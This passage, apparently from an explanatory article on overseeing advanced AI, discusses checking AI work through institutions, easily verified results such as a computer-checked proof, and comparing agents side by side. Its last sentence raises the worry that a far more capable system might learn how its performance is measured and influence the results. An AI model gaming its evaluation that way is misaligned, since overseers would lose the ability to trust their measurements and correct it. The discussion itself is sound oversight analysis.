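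Checks don't have to rely on cleverer checkers, though. Anthropic observes that markets, courts and peer review reward honesty and give people ways to correct mistakes, without making them better judges of truth. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. A computer could verify OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so nobody had to follow the reasoning of 10,000 agents to accept it. Rost similarly suggests limiting a superintelligent system's authority to matters where people can judge the results.

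Comparing agents can help where no such proof exists. The employees with Haiku agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals, but Anthropic could measure the difference by running the same market with different agents. People could judge other agents this way without understanding how they reason. Rost's worry would still apply to a far more capable system, which might work out how people were measuring its performance and influence the results.
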